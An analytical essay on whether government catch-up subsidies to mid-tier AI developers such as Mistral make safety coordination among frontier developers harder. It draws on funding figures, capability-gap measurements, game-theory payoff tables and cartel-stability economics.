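# Does subsidising mid-tier AI developers make coordination on frontier safety harder?

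## The argument and what it assumes

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and governments in Europe, Asia and the Gulf are paying to help other developers catch up. The governments' reasons include economic growth, military independence and avoiding reliance on foreign suppliers. Some leaders of the top companies have begun to call for coordination on safety through common rules on testing and outside review and, in some cases, slower progress. These aims may conflict, because a safety agreement has to hold among everyone who could gain by breaking it, and a successful subsidy may add to that group.

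### The developers and the money

The frontier consists of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few developers able to train them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose models as those that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is a frontier developer.

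A mid-tier developer is a company or public body that trains its own general-purpose models but is months or more behind the frontier. A frontier developer's lead is the time, in months, by which its capabilities are ahead of the mid-tier developer's. Mistral, a French company that launched in 2023, is an example of a mid-tier developer. It makes open-weight models, whose trained parameters it publishes so that anyone can run and modify them.

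A catch-up subsidy is public money, equity, computing time, guaranteed purchases or cheap credit that a government provides to help a developer close its gap to the frontier. Mistral's €3 billion funding round of September 2026 included public equity. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists the Scaleup Europe Fund as a co-leader, and *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) identifies the fund as the European Commission's. Whether the developer could have raised the sum without the state matters more to the argument than the state's return. A trade lawyer might still not call it a subsidy when a public fund buys shares at the same price as private investors, since taxpayers may get their money back.

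The recipient is often a national champion, a company that a government supports because it is domestic and strategically valued. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) gives Mistral as an example. It uses the term both for companies that a government singles out for support and for those that only benefit from officials' general wish to see them grow.

### Four premises

The case against catch-up subsidies, as far as it concerns coordination, runs as follows.

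1. Subsidies bring more developers near the frontier.
2. More parties make restraint harder to agree on and to enforce.
3. Closer rivals race harder, and outsiders limit what the members of an agreement can do.
4. Subsidised entrants do not adopt safety norms readily enough to offset these effects.

Therefore, subsidising mid-tier developers makes coordination on frontier safety harder.

Racing here means putting resources into speed at the expense of safety because one expects rivals to do the same. An outsider is a developer not bound by an agreement others have made.

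Premise 1 is a causal claim, so it depends on what would have happened without the subsidy. If private investors would have put up the same money, the subsidy has not added a developer. The word "near" in the premise is also vague. A developer can matter to an agreement because its models are capable enough to do the harm that the members want to prevent, or because a leader that slowed down would fear losing its place. A developer eighteen months behind may be able to build something dangerous without giving the leader a reason to hurry.

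Premise 2 is about the number of developers, and the racing half of premise 3 is about the gap between them. A subsidy can change one without the other. Suppose three developers lead and a fourth, eighteen months behind them, already takes part in their safety talks. A subsidy that cuts the gap to three months makes the race closer without adding a party to the talks. If the subsidy only saves the fourth developer from bankruptcy, the gap stays the same, but the talks have four parties instead of three. Someone who doubts one of these premises can therefore still reach the conclusion through the other, if premise 1 holds.

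Premise 4 is needed because the conclusion is about a net effect. An entrant might complicate a negotiation but also bring good habits, and the argument fails if the benefit of those habits outweighs the harm from the complication.

The racing half of premise 3 also assumes that coming first is worth a good deal more than coming second. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, openly rely on this assumption in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They analyse what they call the more pessimistic scenarios, in which the first developer has at least a moderate advantage. They grant that a late entrant can sometimes do better, because it can draw on the leader's research and knows more about the market and the regulations. In those cases, speed is worth less and developers have less reason to save time by doing less safety work.

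Frazier raises a related concern about what he calls strong AI sovereignty, where a country draws its data, computing power, talent and energy for AI solely from domestic sources. He argues that governments that treat AI as an instrument of state power steer it towards military uses. Other governments then respond in kind, he says, and international cooperation shrinks as each tries to protect itself. His argument does not depend on premise 1 in the same way, because a country can turn away from cooperation without ever producing a leading model.

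### Three things that "coordination" can mean

A pacing agreement is an agreement among developers or states to advance capabilities more slowly than they could. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for pacing in September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Under Amodei's proposal, training would continue, but companies would take long enough to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate with one another, and democratic governments to attempt the same with authoritarian ones. A subsidy could affect both efforts by adding a company to the industry's talks and giving a government a company of its own to protect.

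A safety standard is an agreed practice, such as testing or outside audit, that does not itself limit the speed of development. In the White House Accord of September 2026, for example, the heads of several leading companies agreed to set up internal controls and have an independent auditor check them, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

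A safety norm is a practice that developers follow, without a formal agreement, because others follow it and expect them to. One example, at least where no law requires it, is publishing a document on how a company will manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way that norms could spread. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. A norm could spread this way without anyone negotiating it or promising to keep following it.

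The boundaries are not sharp. Testing takes time and money, so a standard that requires three months of tests before each release also mildly limits speed. Whether an arrangement will last depends more on what each party would gain by leaving it than on what it is called.

### Two payoff tables

Game theory can model this with two developers, A and B, who have agreed to hold back. Each can keep the agreement or push ahead. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

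| | B holds back | B pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A pushes ahead** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by pushing ahead. If B pushes ahead, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by pushing ahead. Either way A does better by pushing ahead, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both push ahead and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they call breaking the agreement defection. A pacing agreement resembles a prisoner's dilemma if a developer that keeps going while others wait can gain and keep customers or a technical lead.

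Now suppose the two companies are deciding whether to adopt a common auditing standard. If both adopt it, customers and regulators learn to trust one set of results, and both companies benefit. If only one adopts it, that company pays for an audit that nobody recognises.

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A does not adopt** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A's best choice depends on B's. A does better by adopting if B adopts (3 rather than 2) and by staying out if B stays out (2 rather than 0). The outcome is stable if both adopt or both stay out, and both developers prefer the first. This is a coordination game called a Stag Hunt. Neither developer gains by breaking a standard that the other keeps, but each may stay out because it expects the other to.

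Askell and colleagues give a condition that covers both tables. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will cooperate. Let *a* be A's payoff when both cooperate, *b* when A cooperates alone, *c* when A defects alone and *d* when both defect. It is rational for A to cooperate if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

For the pacing agreement, the left side is 3*p* and the right side is 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. The right side is larger by 1 whatever *p* is, so A won't hold back, however much it trusts B, unless something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for defection. For the auditing standard, the condition becomes 3*p* > 2, so A will adopt the standard without any change in the payoffs if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to adopt it.

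A new developer would also affect two terms in the formula. In the pacing game, Askell and colleagues expect a close rival to raise *c*, the value of defecting while the other cooperates, because a small gain in speed can then change who leads. Each side can see that the other is tempted, so *p* falls as well. This is the reasoning behind the racing half of premise 3. A newcomer to the pacing agreement would be as tempted as the existing members, and they would need some way to deter it from defecting.

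In the auditing game, a newcomer that arrives after the others have adopted the standard gains by joining, so nobody has to force it. If it arrives earlier, it may stop the others from adopting. Suppose that adopting benefits a developer only if every developer adopts, and that A thinks each of the others has an independent 90% chance of adopting. With three others, the chance that all of them adopt is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which is above the two-thirds A requires. With a fourth, it falls to about 66%, and A stays out. The extra developer has blocked the standard, even though no developer had anything to gain by cheating. A newcomer's hesitation does much less damage if the standard benefits its users as soon as most developers adopt it.

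The same kind of coordination can fit either table, depending on the circumstances. A standard with slow and expensive audits can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that skips the audits while others comply gets to market sooner. The same is true of a costly norm. Conversely, Askell and colleagues point out that repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a Stag Hunt, since a developer that defects today may face retaliation tomorrow. How much this deters the developer depends partly on its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much it values a gain one period later relative to the same gain now. The tables also leave out partial cooperation and possible uncertainty about whether a company is keeping its word.

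### Harder to coordinate, less safe, worse overall

The conclusion of the four-premise argument is that coordination becomes harder, not that AI becomes less safe or that the world is worse off.

Companies' failure to coordinate sometimes helps everyone else. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which all the companies involved would like to end but which lowers prices for their customers. Antitrust law exists partly to prevent coordination in such cases. Safety is different if careless development harms third parties, because competition then gives nobody enough reason to prevent the harm. Companies can also cooperate on safety without ending competition in general. For example, two companies can follow the same testing rules and still compete on research.

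Safety depends on what developers do, whether or not they have agreed to do it. Four developers might easily sign an agreement that requires almost nothing of them. With a fifth, they might fail to agree on strict rules but each still test their models thoroughly. An entrant could also make an agreement harder to reach and contribute safety research that the others use. To conclude that harder coordination reduces safety, one has to show that the lost agreement would have reduced risk by more than the entrant does.

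Whether a subsidy is worse overall depends partly on things that have little to do with safety. Frazier criticises the drive for sovereignty but notes that AI systems work markedly worse in Arabic, Thai or Punjabi than in English, which gives countries a practical reason to build their own data sets. Mistral presents its models as a way for governments and companies to use AI without giving up control of their data and infrastructure. Delay also postpones benefits, and Amodei, who asks for a slower pace, expects AI to help cure most major diseases. A government could therefore accept all four premises and still fund a developer because it values independence more than the agreement it is putting at risk, or reject them all and refuse because it thinks the money would be wasted.

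## What governments are paying for, and whether it brings developers to the frontier

Public investors bought shares in Mistral in September 2026. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports that the company launched Large 4 a month later and that independent testers ranked it as the best model from outside the United States and China. This is weak evidence for the premise that subsidies bring more developers near the frontier, because Large 4 was already in training when Mistral announced the money, and several Chinese open-weight models scored higher.

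### Who pays, and for what

Some of the public money came from the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Commission finished setting up only in August 2026 (European Commission, *Scaleup Europe Fund to start making investments*, 2026). The Commission has committed €1 billion and hopes other investors, mostly private, will bring the total to about €5 billion. The Commission invests on the same terms as the other investors, and a private equity firm, EQT, picks the companies on commercial grounds (European Innovation Council, *Scaleup Europe Fund*).

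Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg also joined the round, along with about twenty other investors. Mistral did not say in its announcement how much each investor put in, so the public share is unknown, but it may have been small. If the fund, as one of three lead investors, put in a third of the €3 billion, and a fifth of the fund's money is the Commission's, the Commission would have supplied €200 million, or about 7% of the round.

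Mistral could probably have raised most of the sum anyway. A year earlier, ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, had led a round that raised €1.7 billion for the company (Colliander, 2026, *Miljardregn över europeiska AI-jätten när svenska EQT kliver in*). Samsung Electronics led the new one. The European Innovation Council justifies the fund partly as a way to reduce foreign investors' dominance of large funding rounds, and with it the risk that companies move abroad or fall under foreign control. If the main effect is to change who owns companies, then without the subsidy Mistral would have had more American and Asian shareholders, and the number of developers would have been the same. A state-backed lead investor may still have reassured the other investors.

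Europe has promised more money for computing than for buying shares in companies. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, put EU commitments to supercomputers and AI data centres at more than €20 billion. These include Jupiter in Germany, which has 24,000 GPUs (the chips used to train models), and five planned "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Many researchers and companies will share them, so no single developer will get close to their full capacity. A €50 billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund is still a plan. Gupta (2026), in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, points out that the fund depends on private money, and that the EU has tended to miss its targets when it relied on private investors and to meet them when it bought the asset itself or guaranteed the market.

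Other governments support AI in different ways. India's $1.1 billion AI mission backs Sarvam AI, which has built a 105-billion-parameter model for Indian languages, according to Asplund's *$100B sovereign AI boom*. South Korea and Japan have budgets of several billion dollars and want to be self-sufficient from chips to models. In South Korea, developers compete for state support. The Gulf states put their money into data centres meant to serve the whole region. Canada's best-known developer is Cohere, which sells models to businesses.

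Asplund puts government commitments worldwide at more than $100 billion, but it is hard to tell how much of the money in such estimates is public. For example, Asplund describes a $41 billion investment in OpenAI as Japan's, but it came from SoftBank, a private company, and went to a frontier developer, so it was neither public money nor a catch-up subsidy. Abecassis and colleagues put China's spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 at nearly $100 billion, a figure that also combines state and company money.

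### What the frontier costs

Abecassis and colleagues start from an estimate that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $480 million to train. They assume that the cost of the leading training run keeps growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, as it did from 2016 to 2024, so that it reaches about $1.15 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. By a similar method, they estimate that the hardware for the leading computing cluster costs $3 billion in 2025, $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. They caution that the method is unreliable, and note that Amodei had expected runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026. Each figure covers one run or one cluster, and a leading laboratory may pay for several in a year.

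A laboratory's total computing bill is much larger. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), an essay on what it would take for other democracies to build a frontier model, reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, to rent xAI's Colossus cluster, which provides only part of its computing. The table shows how many months of that rent various sums would cover, assuming an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro.

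| | Sum | Months of rent |
|---|---|---|
| India's AI mission | $1.1 billion | 0.9 |
| The Commission's money in the Scaleup Europe Fund | €1 billion | 0.9 |
| Mistral's September 2026 round, public and private | €3 billion | 2.8 |
| The Scaleup Europe Fund at its target size | €5 billion | 4.6 |
| EU commitments to shared computing | €20 billion | 18.4 |

The table overstates what a follower needs. Leaders use much of their computing to serve customers, and a developer with few customers can do without that part. A follower can also learn from what the leaders have already tried. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 GPUs in about two months, or roughly 5.9 million GPU-hours, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). At an assumed price of $10 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost $59 million, about a twentieth of the projected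 cost of the leading run in 2026. This excludes salaries, experiments and failed attempts. Leicht calls the low figures quoted for Chinese models misleading for much the same reason.

### How far behind the followers are

A common measure of AI models is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests them. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes version 4.0 of the index as an average of ten tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a blog post by yaroslavvb, uses the index to measure how many months open-weight models trail proprietary ones. For each open-weight model that beat all earlier open-weight models, it reports how much earlier a proprietary model had reached the same score. The gap was 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), which was the best open-weight model in mid-2026. The widest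 gap was 9.8 months, for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and the narrowest was 2.2 months, for the later DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Those are gaps on the day of release, and they grow until the next release. If no open-weight developer improves on GLM-5.2 for four months, the best open-weight model will then be 7.4 months behind. An average can also hide large differences between tests. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that leading open-weight models scored 43–46% on a hard test of coding and computer use, against 61% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a test that measures both knowledge and made-up answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored −10 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored +26. Outsiders also cannot test models that a laboratory keeps for its own use, so the true lead may be longer than the measured one.

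Mistral's distance from the frontier is given as a ranking rather than a number of months. The preview version of Large 4 scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026, behind open-weight models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Those Chinese models were already available, so Large 4 was further behind the frontier at its launch than they had been at theirs. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that the finished version, after three more weeks of training, scored only 26, tenth of 23 models. The model had improved in between, with its score on one coding test rising from 28% to 41%. Its index score most likely fell because the index had become harder, since Artificial Analysis replaces tests that the best models have mastered.

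Mistral does better on coding. It reports that Large 4 roughly ties with GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents, and uses 47% fewer tokens (units of text) per task. But in a blind comparison of code, graders preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78% of the prompts. If Large 4 is the best model from outside the United States and China, the South Korean, Canadian and Indian models in the same ranking are even further behind.

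Mistral may matter more for dangerous capabilities than its overall ranking suggests. Mistral reports that Large 4 is among the top five models on a cybersecurity index and has the highest score of any model on a test of reproducing and then patching real software flaws. Maier explains that several leading closed models score near zero on that test because they refuse the task. Large 4's place on the index therefore partly reflects those refusals. Still, a model that does such work could matter to an agreement about hacking risks, even if it ranks tenth overall.

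### How recent entrants got there

Six developers have reached the frontier or come fairly close to it since 2023: xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Most relied largely on private money. Meta and Alibaba could draw on revenue from their large existing businesses, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and xAI and Moonshot raised capital from investors. Zhipu is the clearest case of state support, since several Chinese city governments have invested in it through their own funds. Its GLM models are among the strongest open-weight ones, so a developer with state funding can still build strong models, though Zhipu had private investors too.

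Money alone has not been enough to bring developers to the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues think Meta struggled to get there, despite plenty of computing power and data, partly because it had too few leading researchers. xAI built one of the world's largest computing clusters and now rents it to a competitor. Leicht takes both companies' troubles as a sign that private firms see no business case for being second-best.

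If he is right, subsidies could have their largest effect on developers that would otherwise give up. Asplund recounts that Aleph Alpha, a German developer, could not keep up and moved from building general-purpose models into consulting. A government can go on paying for a national champion after a private investor would have stopped, which would keep a developer competing even though it was already falling behind.

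Followers also depend on learning from the leaders. They read published research and hire people who have worked at the leading laboratories, which Leicht describes as a more or less legal form of industrial espionage. They can also train a model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. According to Asplund, Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Abecassis and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's progress more to its own improvements in model design. The two explanations could both be true, and nobody has measured how much each contributed to the catching up.

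Leicht expects it to become harder to stay close behind the leading developers. Developers cannot distil a model that they cannot use, and Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for building rival ones. The leaders' own coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, also speed up their research, so a developer with worse agents falls further behind every month. Up to mid-2026, however, the measured gap between leaders and followers had been shrinking, from nearly ten months to between two and three and a half months. This is evidence against Leicht's view for the models that companies release, but it cannot show whether he is right about the models they keep to themselves.

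### Counting the developers

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each stage of AI production is, from minerals to finished models. The measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which antitrust authorities use. One squares each firm's share of the market, adds up the squares and multiplies by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …)

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. A market split equally among four firms scores 10,000 × 4 × 0.25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American antitrust agencies regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

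| Measure | HHI | Equivalent number |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models, by provider, July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 providers |
| Frontier models, by developer, 2025 | about 490 | 20 developers |
| Frontier models, by country, 2023 | 2,977 | 3.4 countries |
| Frontier models, by country, January–July 2026 | 5,539 | 1.8 countries |

Twenty developers would be a lot of parties to a negotiation, but not all of them are necessarily at the frontier. Akimitsu's sample for 2025 contains 164 "frontier" models, far more than a strict definition would allow. Counting models also gives a model that is ten months behind the same weight as one that sets a record. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) starts its map of the industry from 36 major model providers, and its list still includes Aleph Alpha. The number of developers could therefore range from a handful to several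 dozen, depending on how far behind a developer can be and still count.

The figure for use has a different weakness because it comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) decided against using OpenRouter in *Economies of Open Intelligence* because its users and models are a limited selection and its data favour models that are hard to reach elsewhere. They instead counted downloads of open models from the Hugging Face website. Among models less than a year old, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025, American ones 15.8% and French ones 1.0%. Individuals and online communities, many of which adapt other developers' models, accounted for much of the rest.

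The figures by country are the most useful for testing the first premise. The country index has nearly doubled, whereas it should have fallen if catch-up subsidies had been bringing new countries near the frontier. The 2026 figure rests on only 23 models, but the 2025 data support the same conclusion. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 models and American ones 68, and those two shares alone produce an index of about 4,040. The largest European programmes are too recent to show up in these data, so the trend is better evidence about earlier support than about the Scaleup Europe Fund.

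### Money for hosting and applications

Subsidised developers spend only part of their money on catching up with the frontier. Mistral, a French national champion, said its new capital would expand its frontier research and its capacity to train powerful models. According to Colliander, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said the money would also go into data centres and renting out computing capacity. Microsoft agreed in July 2026 to a large deal for capacity in Mistral's European data centres. In August, Mistral added Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to those that customers can run on its platform, according to its *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*. European companies can now rent that model from Mistral while keeping their data in Europe.

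Much of the other spending on sovereign AI is similar. Indonesia built its Sahabat-AI models with help from Google Cloud, Nvidia, Alibaba's Qwen models and Tsinghua University in China, according to Asplund. These models and Sarvam's may be good uses of public money, but they do not add a developer that the leaders would fear or need to include in a pacing agreement.

However, a government that decided to compete seriously at the frontier could start with computing capacity it had paid for as hosting. Mistral plans to build up to one gigawatt by 2030, and the frontier project Leicht describes would need five or six. Leicht's plan includes taking public supercomputers away from the researchers who now use them.

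### Whether a larger project could succeed

Abecassis and colleagues agree with Leicht that a single country's champion will stay behind the frontier. They argue that a partnership of countries other than the United States and China could reach it by pooling computing, data and researchers. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers either come from such countries or work in them. Not all of these researchers would be readily available, because some left for American laboratories and would have to be persuaded to return.

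Leicht thinks a project of this kind would cost about $500 billion over four years. The largest item is $275–300 billion for roughly three million advanced chips and the data centres to house them. He adds $65 billion for staff, $25 billion to buy out about half of the existing developers in these countries, and $80 billion to maintain voters' support, for instance through cheaper electricity and payments to regions that host data centres. He calls his figures rough and expects no group of governments to pay.

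Leicht's $500 billion and the Oxford blueprint's €20 billion differ partly because they would pay for different things. Abecassis and colleagues argue that existing and planned European computing, plus what partners could add, would probably be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, though they concede that keeping up would probably take much more. Leicht's figure covers a whole laboratory, including years of experiments and its own coding agents.

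They also disagree about method. Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership to bet on approaches that need less scale and to specialise in reliability. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral as evidence that developers can achieve a lot with less money, describing their performance as below the frontier but comparable to it. Leicht thinks new approaches are unlikely to succeed, and expects that if a better method exists, a laboratory with more computing power would find it first. Mistral's record since the blueprint came out supports Leicht's view. It has improved a great deal but is still behind Chinese developers that are themselves behind the frontier.

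American pressure may be a harder problem than money. Leicht wrote his essay after the US government, for domestic security reasons, used export controls to shut down Fable 5, which was then Anthropic's leading model. Other countries lost access as a side effect. He expects Washington to restrict chip sales to any foreign project that looks likely to succeed. One company supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, according to Akimitsu, so a restriction would be easy to impose. Abecassis and colleagues mention in a note that their plan assumes continued access to American hardware, but do not say what the partners should do if they lose it.

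Leicht proposes threatening retaliation. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so Europe could withhold something American companies need. The threat would be stronger with South Korea in the coalition, because two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory for AI chips are Korean. But Leicht doubts that South Korea would reliably join, since it depends on the United States for its security.

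If the chips did arrive, Leicht thinks the project could have a model a few months behind the frontier within months of opening its first data centres, and a frontier model about two years after launch. He and the Oxford group both believe enough public money could add a frontier developer. Governments have so far committed much less money than Leicht estimates is needed, and have spread it over many recipients and purposes. The first premise is plausible for a project on the scale Leicht proposes but doubtful for most current subsidies, although these may keep some mid-tier developers in business. A project like his might even reduce the number of developers, because it would absorb the teams of companies such as Mistral and Cohere.

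## How the number of parties affects an agreement to hold back

Even a subsidy that only keeps a mid-tier developer in business leaves one more party than there would be without it, and according to the second premise, each extra party makes restraint harder to agree on and enforce. Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, groups of competing firms that agree to raise prices or cut output. Cartel members face the same kind of prisoner's dilemma as the parties to a pacing agreement.

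### When the threat to end an agreement is enough

Firms that compete repeatedly can deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating. Suppose *N* identical firms sell the same product and agree on a high price. They split a total profit of π equally each period, so each earns π/*N*. A firm that cuts its price slightly wins every customer and earns almost π for one period. The others then abandon the agreement, competition pushes the price down to cost, and no firm makes a profit from then on.

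With a discount factor of δ, a firm that keeps the agreement expects π/*N* × (1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals π/(*N*(1 − δ)). It won't cheat if this is at least π, or

δ ≥ (*N* − 1)/*N*.

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, derive this condition and explain why an extra firm makes collusion harder to sustain. Each firm's share of the future profit shrinks, but a firm that cheats can still take the whole market.

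Price competition is an extreme case, because the smallest price cut wins every customer. Firms that compete by choosing how much to produce gain less from cheating, and they also lose less when cooperation ends. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application* (2012) sets up the standard version, in which any breach sends the firms back for good to the output each would choose for itself. Assume that the price falls in a straight line as total output rises, and scale the market so that a cartel of all the firms earns 36 per period. With three firms, each earns 12 by cooperating, 16 by cheating for one period and 9 after cooperation ends. Cheating therefore gains a firm 4 once and costs it 3 in every later period. It isn't worth it if δ is at least 4/(4 + 3), or 0.57. For *N* firms the condition is

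δ ≥ (*N* + 1)²/((*N* + 1)² + 4*N*).

The table gives both thresholds, along with the highest interest rate per period at which the agreement would hold.

| Firms | Price competition: lowest δ | Highest interest rate | Quantity competition: lowest δ | Highest interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.53 | 89% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% | 0.57 | 75% |
| 6 | 0.83 | 20% | 0.67 | 49% |
| 8 | 0.88 | 14% | 0.72 | 40% |

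With three firms competing on price, the agreement holds if each values a euro next period at 67 cents or more today, and with eight firms the threshold rises to 88 cents. Each new firm raises this threshold by less than the one before. The third firm adds 17 cents, while the twenty-first adds only 0.2 cents. A subsidy that turned three frontier developers into four would therefore matter far more than one that turned twenty into twenty-one.

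These thresholds are fairly easy to meet. If firms can respond to cheating within a year and discount the future at 10% a year, the formulas imply that an agreement can hold among up to 11 firms under price competition and up to 37 under quantity competition. The number of firms becomes decisive only when something else makes future profits less valuable or slows the response to cheating.

### Slow responses, breakthroughs and secret cheating

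Ivaldi and colleagues show that if firms need *T* periods to respond to a breach, δ to the power *T*, rather than δ, has to meet the threshold. *Repeated play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly* (Rao, 2015) adds a probability α that the market ends after any period, which raises the threshold for price competition to (*N* − 1)/(*N*(1 − α)).

Slower responses and the chance of a breakthrough both greatly reduce the number of firms that can sustain an agreement. If the same firms, discounting at 10% a year, need two years to respond, the largest group that can hold together falls from 11 to 5. If there is also a 20% chance each year that a breakthrough ends the competition, it falls to 2. A group of four could therefore hold together in the first two cases but not in the third.

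The third case may be closest to frontier AI, where a developer might hope that one advance will put it permanently ahead. If so, it has little reason to fear that its rivals will resume racing later. Askell and colleagues note that developers may instead have to keep competing indefinitely to stay ahead, in which case the threat of renewed racing would be a stronger deterrent. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude more generally that collusion is harder in innovative markets, whether the innovation comes from a member of the agreement or from a newcomer.

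The mere prospect of entry can weaken an agreement. In another example, two firms face some chance each period that a newcomer will wipe out that period's profit. If the chance is 50%, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.67, as it would if a third firm joined permanently. By the same logic, a government's promise to fund a challenger could make existing developers less willing to hold back, even before the challenger has trained a model.

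So far we have assumed that firms know when one of them cheats. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartels are unstable mainly because members can cheat in secret, and that cheating gets harder to detect as the number of members grows. A firm often has to infer cheating from a fall in its own sales. If one of two equal firms secretly raises its sales by 20% at the other's expense, the other loses 20% of its sales and will probably notice. If one of six equal firms does the same, each of the other five loses only 4%, which it could mistake for an ordinary bad month.

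For AI developers, the equivalent of a bad month is a rival's unexpectedly good model, which could come from a forbidden training run or just from a clever idea. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance per year of an innocent advance that looks like a breach. The chance of at least one false alarm per year is then about 14% with three developers and about 34% with eight. The developers can't ignore these alarms, because one that had cheated could then claim its advance was innocent too. Ivaldi and colleagues find that firms in this position have to punish apparent breaches even when they may be innocent, and that they keep the punishment as short as they can while still deterring cheating.

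The number of inspections needed also depends on who does them. If every developer inspects every other, three developers need six inspections and eight need 56. If one auditor inspects them all, three developers need three inspections and eight need eight.

### Unequal developers

Real developers differ in size, cost and ability, and these differences can matter as much as the number of developers. In Ivaldi and colleagues' analysis of market shares, a firm with a share *s* of the cartel's profit gains 1 − *s* by taking the rest, so it keeps the agreement only if δ is at least 1 − *s*. The smallest member is therefore the most tempted to break the agreement, and the same reasoning applies to larger groups.

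| Members' shares of the profit | Lowest δ for the smallest member |
|---|---|
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.90 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.67 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.75 |
| 30%, 30%, 30%, 10% | 0.90 |

Suppose three developers have the shares in the first row. A subsidy that raises the smallest developer's share until all three are equal lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.67. If the three instead start with equal shares and a subsidy creates a fourth developer with a 10% share, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.90. Both subsidies could be described as helping a smaller developer compete, but the first makes the agreement easier to keep and the second makes it harder.

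Ivaldi and colleagues warn against reading too much into market shares, which usually reflect deeper differences. When costs differ, the strongest member is the most likely to cheat. A low-cost firm can still make money in a price war, so it has less to fear if cooperation ends. In their two-firm example with equal shares, a cost difference worth a quarter of the low-cost firm's profit margin raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.67. Giving the low-cost firm more of the market can lower it to 0.57. A firm with a better product is in the same position as one with lower costs.

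Capacity has a similar effect, as long as the smaller firms can't supply the whole market between them. The threshold then equals the largest firm's share of total capacity, because rivals with little capacity can't do it much harm. For AI, capacity might mean computing power. A leader that owns most of it, or is a year ahead, can expect to win if everyone goes back to racing, so the followers' threat to resume racing does little to deter it. A subsidy that helps an existing follower catch up makes the threat more serious.

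Cheikbossian and Mahenc (2012) analyse both effects in a model where several firms cooperate while a firm with lower costs stays outside. Cooperation is harder to sustain when more firms take part or when their cost disadvantage is larger. If mid-tier developers tried to keep a safety agreement among themselves, then, subsidies would make it easier to sustain if they made those developers more efficient, and harder if they increased their number.

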